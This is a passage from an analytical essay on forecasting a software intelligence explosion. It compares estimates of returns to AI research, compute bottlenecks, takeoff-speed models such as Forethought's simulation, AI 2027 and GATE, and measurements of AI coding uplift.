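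These values are based on the assumption that doubling training efficiency also doubles AI's research labour. Greenblatt had guessed that it slightly more than doubles labour. Davidson replied that a doubling of efficiency was worth about two doublings of labour, which would raise r from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt found this persuasive and moved to about 60%, after allowing for Davidson's argument that returns worsen as software approaches its limits. Greenblatt expects returns to worsen more sharply near those limits than Forethought's straight line implies, based partly on the history of semiconductors.

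*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a much lower result, based on data from AI companies. It uses annual growth of about 3-fold for software, 3.7-fold for compute and 2.3-fold for labour, and gives compute two thirds of the research input. The returns to both inputs together are then about 0.96, but the returns to labour alone (r) are only 0.32. With Greenblatt's compute share of 0.4, r would double to 0.64.

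In the newest calibration, from Cunningham and colleagues, software and total research effort both grow threefold a year, so the combined returns are 1. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share of the research input is also a third, r with fixed compute is about 0.33. The returns would be lower if growth in research effort has since sped up more than growth in software. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

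The last column below repeats each calculation with software growing tenfold a year.

| Estimate | Software growth a year | Returns to labour and compute together | r with compute fixed | r if software grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, corrected | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, with labour at a third | 3-fold | 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

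None of these values includes Forethought's capability adjustment. Doubling them would put Greenblatt's estimate above 1 at either rate of software growth, and the other two above 1 only at the faster rate.

### How fast software is improving now

Some evidence suggests that language-model software has been doubling roughly every seven months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three estimates nearly agree: 8 months from Epoch AI, 6 implied by a guess from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7.5 implied by a study of AI prices. But Epoch AI measured the compute needed for training, while the price study tracked the price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than if they had measured the same thing.

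Estimates in the wider literature vary much more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects estimates of software progress in pretraining whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess for the whole training process is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Measure | Growth a year | Doubling time |
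|---|---|---|
| Training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pretraining efficiency (Epoch AI, 2024) | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Whole training process (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Whole training process (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| Catch-up progress | 60-fold | 2 months |

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives the highest figure. Catch-up progress means reaching an existing level of ability with less compute, and it may be much easier than advancing the frontier. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, but only after someone has built the larger one. The estimate leaves out proprietary models without good compute figures, and its author expects this to make the result too low.

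Uncertainty about the pace of software progress makes r, the combined returns to labour and compute, uncertain too. If research input triples each year, Ho's range of twofold to fiftyfold annual progress gives an r of 0.6 to 3.6. Better data on research staff would not settle the value of r while the pace of software progress remains this uncertain.

To estimate this growth, researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. One approach fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute used to reach it, but so few models reach each level that a single trend line can imply progress of 30,000-fold a year. Another approach fits a statistical model to all the data. Ho used it in an earlier paper, which assumed that every company had equally good software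 at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimate far too high or too low, with true growth perhaps as much as nine times slower.

Most estimates also miss improvements made after pretraining, which would make the estimates too low. They could be too high, though, if companies train models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally useful elsewhere. Epoch AI still thinks efficiency probably grows several-fold a year, partly because direct comparisons support it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year.

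### Algorithms, scale and data

If training had become ten times as efficient each year, it would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements save more compute in larger models. If so, measured efficiency can grow when companies train bigger models, even if researchers discover nothing new.

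The main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI discusses in detail. They compared modern Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 calculations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that compute. Extending the trend to 10^23 calculations gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of that gain comes from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.

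Cunningham and colleagues say this work shows conclusively that progress has favoured large models. They describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a level set by training compute. Automated researchers might then invent excellent algorithms but gain little from them until their company bought more chips. Ho is more cautious because the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, and below 10^17 for the older design. Applying the conclusion to today's models therefore means extending the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho wrote, though training compute grew little, so scale alone can't explain the improvement.

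Better data may explain much of the rest. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they select data carefully, buy more from specialist companies, and use AI to generate examples of the tasks they want a model to learn. Training a model on another model's outputs can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But some studies of software progress tried to exclude models trained this way and still found very fast growth, so Ho doubts that data explains everything.

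If data drives progress, counting only algorithm researchers gives them too much credit, because the calculation should also include money spent on data and the compute used to generate it. How automation would affect progress is still unclear. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of pretraining data is a one-time gain, but they think AI might help produce much more of the material used later in training.

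Forethought makes some allowance for scale through its factor of 9/16, while the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model use the same β however large the training runs are. If scale has driven much of the measured progress, models without such an allowance will overestimate how far software can improve on fixed hardware. The old AI 2027 timelines model effectively set β to zero, which made its forecast too early. Underestimating recent software progress has the opposite effect, because it makes the returns to research look worse than they are.

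### Exponential on one scale, linear on another

Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Chess programs have gained Elo rating points at a roughly constant rate. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Erdil and colleagues had to choose a scale for their 2024 chess study. They converted Elo ratings into computing efficiency, counting about 99 points as a doubling. If they had put the ratings themselves into the growth law, they would have found much lower returns to research.

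Doubling times also depend on the scale used to measure capability. If a measure of AI capability doubles every six months, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every six months, so each doubling of the logarithm takes twice as long as the one before. AI progress may therefore be accelerating on one scale but not on another. For example, linear growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index is compatible with exponential growth in effective compute, because the index rises roughly with the logarithm of compute.

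Some conclusions about growth don't depend on the scale used to measure it. If a quantity reaches infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the threshold for this kind of growth is the same for any two measures that grow without limit together. The threshold for faster-than-exponential growth can differ between such measures.

Forethought's model partly avoids the problem by measuring software in research labour, which also drives the next improvement. The threshold for accelerating progress depends on the unit. If each doubling of training efficiency provides two doublings of research labour, progress accelerates when the returns measured in training efficiency exceed 0.5 instead of 1. Ord's argument therefore supports using some conversion factor for capability, but it doesn't establish whether that factor should be 1.7, 2 or 2.5.

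Some measures can reach infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. An AI's average time between failures becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a given set of tasks. METR's time horizon behaves similarly, so an AI with an infinite horizon on METR's tasks could still be worse than a person at learning from experience or having original ideas.

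## Compute: held fixed in the models, growing in the world

Estimates of r depend heavily on what happens to compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives an r of 0.96, which drops to 0.32 if compute stops growing. So far, compute has kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A model that leaves out this growth will forecast too slow a takeoff.

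A model that counts only labour will err in the other direction and forecast too fast a takeoff, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. An enormous AI workforce sharing a fixed supply of chips may spend much of its time waiting for results. Adding experiment compute to the AI 2027 timeline model made its forecast about a year later.

### How far labour can replace compute

The growth law multiplies labour by compute, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Economists have a more general formula that also allows for hard bottlenecks:

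R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is the research input, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, each relative to its level today. Here a is labour's weight, not the scaling constant in the growth law. Rho (ρ) sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the growth law's version, L^a × C^(1 − a).

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), describes how companies respond to prices. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per worker.

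If ρ is negative, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and R approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5, this ceiling is 2 when ρ is −1 and about 100 when ρ is −0.15, the median in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The last column below shows the effect of a 900-fold increase in labour, which Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation.

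| ρ | Elasticity | Research input with unlimited labour | Research input with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 0 | 1 | No ceiling | 30 |

Duplicated effort further reduces the effect on the pace of progress. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, a hundredfold rise in research input speeds up software progress by a factor of about 16.

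### Davidson's case for a weak bottleneck

In his Forethought note replying to Erdil and Barnett, Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15. He thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

One of his reasons is that the estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 0. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses eventually invent production methods suited to whichever input is abundant. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

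The estimates also concern larger workforces, not more capable ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises a similar problem with a benchmark model of AI research. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

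Finally, Davidson argues that AI companies need only one way to improve AI without many large experiments. They might learn from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have AI generate its own training data. This argument works only if the chosen method can also produce large improvements, and he gives little evidence about how much improvement any of them would produce.

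Davidson concludes from his range for ρ that compute is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages. He says the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until AI contributes around 100,000 times as much research labour as humans do, but under the formula it appears to matter sooner. With 900 times the labour, after adjusting for duplicated effort, progress is 7.7 times as fast at a ρ of 0 but only 4 times as fast at −0.2. The higher figure is close to the median jump of 8 in Forethought's simulation.

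The effect on later doublings is even larger. At a ρ of −0.2, a 900-fold increase in labour cuts labour's share of the research input from 0.5 to 0.2, and r falls in proportion. Doublings would then shorten after the jump only if r had been above about 2.5 before it. Only 18% of Forethought's range for r is above 2.5, while nearly 60% is above the usual threshold of 1. Even a mild bottleneck therefore makes an explosion much less likely, unless better software also relieves the shortage of experiments.

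### What researchers need compute for

Davidson expects that kind of relief, because more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If those experiments remain informative, labour and experiments grow together, and the research input grows in proportion to software whatever the value of ρ. Progress then accelerates if λ exceeds β, which is easier to satisfy than the usual condition that λα exceeds β.

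The outlook is worse if researchers need experiments almost as large as the company's biggest training runs. Better software makes both the experiments and the leading models more capable, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. That number depends only on the company's research compute relative to the size of its biggest training runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both possibilities with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labour and compute can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu measured this response across 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, controlling for lasting differences between the companies.

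Their first model treats raw compute as the second input to research. The other uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which adjusts for the growing size of training runs. The table gives estimates of the elasticity of substitution from both models.

| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
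| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity of 2.58 means labour can readily replace compute. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages.

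The choice between the two models largely determines whether an explosion is possible. If the elasticity is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth is that λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, software can explode only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

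Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the second regression, so the regression's close fit isn't evidence that it is right.

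Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time would.

The first estimate uses better data but also has problems. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the adjustment changed it completely. The estimate is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. When compute prices are calculated differently, the elasticity falls to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, although the margin of error includes 1. With equal weights, that elasticity would cap research input at about 330 times today's level.

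History provides some evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Davidson points out that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential and extra researchers couldn't replace them, software progress should have slowed. Existing estimates show no clear slowdown, though they are too imprecise to rule one out. A reader of the Forethought note made a related objection to formulas in which compute and labour substitute poorly for each other. Compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than labour, yet companies still want both in roughly similar proportions. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal starting shares, a thousandfold rise in compute per worker would have pushed labour's share of research spending to 94%, but Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at around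 two thirds.

This second argument is about raw compute, so it doesn't help if researchers need ever larger experiments. Chan and colleagues therefore call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They accept that a software intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and further research could improve those predictions.

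Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. A company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many useful improvements each group finds, to estimate how far people can make up for scarce compute. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace large ones. But only a company with enough compute for a frontier training run can test methods at that scale, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments would fully settle the question.

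### Software growth when compute keeps growing

In the growth law, rising compute changes the outlook most when r is below 1. After full automation, software's growth rate is proportional to C^(λ(1−α)) × S^(λα−β). The exponent on S is negative when r is below 1, so progress in software slows further growth while extra compute speeds it up. The two effects cancel when software grows at this rate:

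g_S = λ(1 − α) × g_C / (β − λα)

Here g_C is the growth rate of experiment compute. If software grows faster than g_C, diminishing returns slow it down, and if it grows more slowly, the extra compute speeds it up. Software therefore settles into steady exponential growth, whereas with fixed compute each doubling would take longer than the last.

If α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 0.6. The formula becomes 0.3 × g_C / 0.2, so software grows 1.5 times as fast as compute. If compute doubles every seven months, software doubles every 4.7 months. With fixed compute, each software doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

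If human researchers did the work instead of AI, and their number grew 2.3-fold a year, the same law would give a software doubling time of 6.9 months. Full automation therefore makes software progress about 50% faster in the long run, no matter how large the initial jump is.

The formula counts only the extra experiments, so it still underestimates software growth if the company also uses new chips to run more AI researchers. If compute for AI researchers grows at the same rate as compute for experiments, the numerator becomes λ × g_C and the software doubling time in the example halves to 2.3 months.

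If ρ is negative and AI labour is abundant, experiment compute becomes a hard bottleneck. The research input eventually grows only as fast as experiment compute, and software grows at λ × g_C / β, which in the example means doubling every 5.8 months. The table gives the eventual software doubling time for three values of r, with compute doubling every seven months. I keep α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6 throughout, so r varies only with β.

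| r before any hard bottleneck | Only experiment compute grows | Compute for AI researchers grows too | Both grow, but experiments are a hard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.5 months | 5.3 months | 8.8 months |
| 0.6 | 4.7 months | 2.3 months | 5.8 months |
| 0.8 | 1.8 months | 0.9 months | 4.4 months |

If r is below 1, software progress can't become a runaway loop, but it can still be very fast. At an r of 0.8, software could double every month for as long as the chip supply kept growing at its recent rate. A hard bottleneck matters most when r is high, because it ties the pace of software progress to the pace of chip production.

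### Models in which the economy pays for compute

These calculations treat the growth of compute as given. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tried to explain that growth with a simulation, the Full Takeoff Model. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His model therefore mostly covers the years before a software intelligence explosion.

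Davidson calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the developer's spending. His best guess was that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold during takeoff, though he thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

In each cycle of the simulation, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI then speeds up software research, chip research and the production of ordinary goods and services. Better software and chips raise effective compute directly, and a larger economy pays for bigger training runs. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives each of the three kinds of work a production function like the one for R above, so scarce inputs can hold them back. In software research, the scarce input is compute for experiments.

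With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of this work and 5 years if it does. When he varied the inputs at random, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5 years. The online description of the model gives a median of 3.6 years. Davidson also expected AI to go from matching human professionals at almost all cognitive tasks to far exceeding them in less than a year, mainly because AI would make software research more than ten times as productive.

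The model's structure has held up better than its inputs, some of which now look too slow. Davidson deliberately assumed that software for training advanced AI doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years, while recent estimates for language models are mostly under nine months. He also expected world spending on AI compute to double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential. Even allowing for better chips, that implies far slower growth in compute than the recent seven-month doubling of the chip supply.

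Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also calculates how much the world should invest. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximise the lifetime well-being of a typical household. Investment in AI buys more chips and pays for research into better hardware and software. The resulting AI automates more tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

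In this model, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Most of the spending comes before AI produces much, because the planner foresees the returns. The economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3% a year. Even under conservative assumptions, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

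Epoch AI advises against treating these figures as precise predictions. With the default settings, the planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. Real investors are less certain about the future, and the model has an optional setting for that uncertainty. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, although many tasks would need robots or other equipment.

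Ryan Greenblatt found another gap when reviewing GATE for Epoch AI. As far as Greenblatt could tell, the model doesn't distinguish compute for experiments from compute for training and running AI, even though experiments probably used more compute than either training or running AI. GATE therefore includes the growth of compute but has no separate bottleneck for experiments.

| Model | Growth in compute | Experiment compute | Likely error from its treatment of compute |
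|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought simulation | None | Labour can always make up for it | Too slow from the first, too fast from the second |
| AI 2027 timeline model | Faster than its developers later expected | Left out | Too fast |
| AI Futures Model | Included, but without AI's effect on chip supply | Limits the gain from coding labour | Too slow |
| Kwa's model | Included, with a slowdown after 2029 | Labour can make up for it, but only weakly | Unclear |
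| Full Takeoff Model | Depends on research and the economy | Can limit software research | Too slow, with its 2023 inputs |
| GATE | Chosen by the planner | Not separate | Too fast |

### AI that designs and builds chips

AI can increase the supply of compute by designing better chips and helping to manufacture more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

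The higher odds for hardware fit the figures in the Full Takeoff Model. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, compared with 1.25 doublings for software. Making more chips of an existing design is easier still, because it doesn't require researchers to keep finding new ideas.

But the loops most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest. A company can use better software almost immediately, while Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The hardware loops could therefore be strong enough to sustain acceleration and still contribute little to a takeoff that lasted only months.

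The loops also strengthen one another. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for explosive growth in a network of research fields, where progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if no single loop could do so.

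A simplified case with two fields shows why. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. If doubling their number eventually produces 0.8 doublings of software efficiency, the software loop alone is below the threshold of 1. If AI also does 5% of the work in chip research, doubling the number of AI researchers produces only 0.05 doublings of chip research effort. At five doublings of performance per doubling of effort, that adds 0.25 doublings of chip performance, bringing the total to 1.05, just above the threshold. Better chips would also allow more experiments, which this calculation leaves out.

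In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinite result is best read as a sign of rapid acceleration followed by some limit that the model lacks. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks AI can't do need not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

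Cunningham and colleagues explain that, under the full condition, the economic loop can run through training compute alone, with no improvement in software. Software-only models miss this possibility. In principle, growth could accelerate this way even if the returns to software research were poor, but the acceleration would depend on how quickly AI affects revenue and how quickly companies can turn money into chips.

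### How long the growth in compute can last

Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are already investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on further expansion, but don't say when any of these limits would take effect.

A rough calculation shows when money might run short. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every three years, as Davidson initially forecast in the Full Takeoff Model, spending would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year to keep the supply of compute growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach 50 times its early 2025 level, or about a tenth of world output, in early 2029. Compute could still grow after that, but its growth would depend increasingly on better chips and a larger economy.

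Faster progress in chips would postpone the slowdown. If the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every 0.8 years, spending wouldn't reach a tenth of world output until about 2036. Davidson thought such a pace possible once cumulative spending on chip research grew by 17% a year. But past research makes up most of that total, so new spending changes its growth rate slowly. Even if annual spending began growing by 17% a year instead of 5%, the cumulative total would take about eight years to reach a growth rate above 10% a year. Automated researchers might add to the total much faster than human ones.

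A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's chip supply by taking up a larger share of it, until that share reaches its limit. In 2023, Davidson estimated that the share of the world's chips used by the largest training run could still grow 10- to 100-fold after 2030.

The date of full automation therefore affects how fast software improves afterward. In the example with an r of 0.6 and only experiment compute growing, software eventually doubles every 4.7 months if compute keeps growing at its recent rate. If compute grows only 1.25-fold a year, the lowest rate in Kwa's schedule, software doubles about every two years. Automated researchers that arrived in 2028 could benefit from several years of rapid compute growth, while equally capable ones a decade later might have to rely mostly on better software.

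## Labour: partial automation, hiring and the speed-up already measured

Forethought's main simulation starts on the day AI takes over all the research at a company. It represents everything before that day only through its starting values, although AI already writes code and helps run experiments. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. The same objection applies to models that start at full automation.

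### Before AI does all the research

AI automates research task by task, and the tasks it can't yet do limit the speed-up, as in Kwa's model. A forecast that leaves out this period of partial automation will predict too fast a takeoff if some tasks take years to automate.

Hiring also matters in this period. In the earlier example with an r of 0.6 (α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5), software doubles every 6.9 months while staff grows 2.3-fold a year and compute doubles every seven months. If staff growth fell to 10% a year, as Kwa assumes it will after 2029, software would eventually double only every 10.8 months. To offset the slower hiring, AI would have to multiply each employee's productivity by about 2.1 every year. A forecast that extends the recent pace of software progress without allowing for slower hiring will probably put full automation too early. Hiring hardly matters after full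 automation, when Forethought expects automated researchers to outnumber human ones by orders of magnitude.

### More researchers or faster ones

Most of these models also treat research labour as one quantity, but AI can add to it in two ways. A company can run more copies, which work in parallel and sometimes duplicate effort. It can also run copies that think faster, and the extra speed requires no extra coordination.

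Forethought estimates separately how much software progress would speed up from having 30 AI copies per human researcher and from each copy thinking 30 times as fast. With its median values, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. The exponent, λα, accounts for both duplicated effort and the shortage of compute. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a larger factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, because only the shortage of compute limits this gain. The two effects multiply to make progress about 15 times as fast.

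The same 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 7.7 times as fast if it consisted entirely of extra copies working at human speed, and 30 times as fast if it consisted entirely of faster thinking.

After the jump, the simulation counts every software gain as extra copies, although a doubling of thinking speed is then worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies (0.5 / 0.3). Forethought's definition of a software doubling includes faster thinking in principle, but the evidence for its conversion factor of 2 concerns capability, and Forethought allows for speed only by judgement. If software research mainly makes AI think faster, the simulated progress is probably too slow.

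### How large the jump might be

Davidson and Houlden compared the figure of 15 with several other estimates, including two from a survey of five AI researchers who considered the same system of 30 fast copies per human. The researchers first guessed directly that total AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, such as fewer bugs and more small experiments, the mean rose to 14. Davidson and Houlden doubled both numbers, to 10 and 28, because software accounts for only half of recent progress and would have to produce the whole speed-up. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the same five people gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly three.

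Another estimate uses interviews for AI 2027, in which researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. At full automation, each unit of labour would have 1/900 as much compute as before. If each further tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by another 40%, research would be about 200 times as fast. The published estimate is 21 times, so its additional assumptions affect the result more than the interviews do. Greenblatt's guess that researchers would be 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute would give a speed-up of 59 times under the same calculation.

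The AI 2027 forecasters also estimated specific gains from smaller experiments, better priorities, better experiments and less wasted compute. They arrived at 5 for a superhuman coder and 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. The coder lacks the best researchers' taste, and Forethought considers it roughly comparable to its own version of full automation. The 417 is for a more capable system that matches the company's best human researcher.

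| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Survey of five researchers, direct guess | 10 |
| Same survey, source by source | 28 |
| Interviews about working with less compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's specific gains, superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027's specific gains, superhuman AI researcher | 417 |
| Simple growth model | 15 |

Greenblatt and Lifland have also considered the reverse case, a company with a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of the speed. Anyone who expects that company to progress far more slowly has a reason to expect a large gain from automation, but the thought experiment gives no specific number.

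The geometric mean of the estimates, excluding the 417, is about 13. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easiest improvements before full automation. This choice affects their estimated chance of three years of progress in one year, which roughly tracks the chance that the initial speed-up is at least 6. Centring an equally wide range on 13 would have raised the chance of an initial speed-up that large from about 60% to nearly 80%.

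### Spreading the boost over five years

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which automation arrives gradually. At first, AI adds 10% to the pace of software progress. Its contribution then grows linearly over five years to a maximum drawn from the same range of 2 to 32. They tie this growth to compute, which doubles 12 times over the five years.

| Result | Sudden automation | Gradual automation |
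|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | 12% | 24% |

Surprisingly, the chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles in the version with a gradual start. Davidson and Houlden think this is because they changed the inputs. This version begins earlier, when software has more room to improve, so they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the limits from 11 years of progress to 14. As a result, r starts above 1 in 74% of draws, up from 58%, and the limits are more than ten years of progress away in 90%, up from 60%.

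Software progress uses up some of that room before AI help reaches its maximum. With a maximum of 8, software progress averages between four and five times its recent pace over the five years, even if better software adds no research labour. That is more than 20 years' worth of software progress, or over ten years of total progress out of the 14 available. So in a typical run, much of the explosion happens before automation is complete.

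The gradual version is also too fast because research labour grows in step with software in its equations from the first day, when AI adds only a tenth to the pace and people still do nearly all the work. Human hiring could provide some of that growth, but the model has no separate term for it. The rise from 17% to 32% is therefore weak evidence that gradual automation itself produces a bigger explosion.

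### What trials and surveys measure

Researchers can now measure the early part of this process, but their measurements disagree. In trials with software developers covered in METR's February progress report (2026), AI made coding 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who found AI most useful were less likely to take part.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, with their estimates of coding uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, and 4 for its more capable successor, Mythos. Greenblatt's estimate was lower, at about 1.6. The trials and surveys covered different people using different models, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in uplift.

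In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's staff survey offered little evidence about risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it. It also asks for senior staff's estimates of a more precise quantity, such as how much faster each researcher effectively works.

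Another problem is that people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Someone might build a chart four times as fast even though it is worth little to anyone. In a larger survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and about value, as the respondent's team or managers would judge it.

Code output doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, and Kwa has used Anthropic's figures to estimate researcher uplift. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. If engineers used to spend half their time on other work that they can't skip or speed up, instant coding could at most double their useful output. If their code output more than doubles, either AI has also sped up the other work or some of the code adds little. One commenter on Kwa's analysis gave an example of the second case, in which a team could test more product ideas in code but found good ones about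 as often as before.

These differences change how soon forecasters expect full coding automation. Kokotajlo's August calculation assumes that the amount by which coding uplift exceeds 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, going from an uplift of 2 to 20, the level of an automated coder, takes 21 months. Starting from 1.2, the top of METR's trial range, it takes 33 months.

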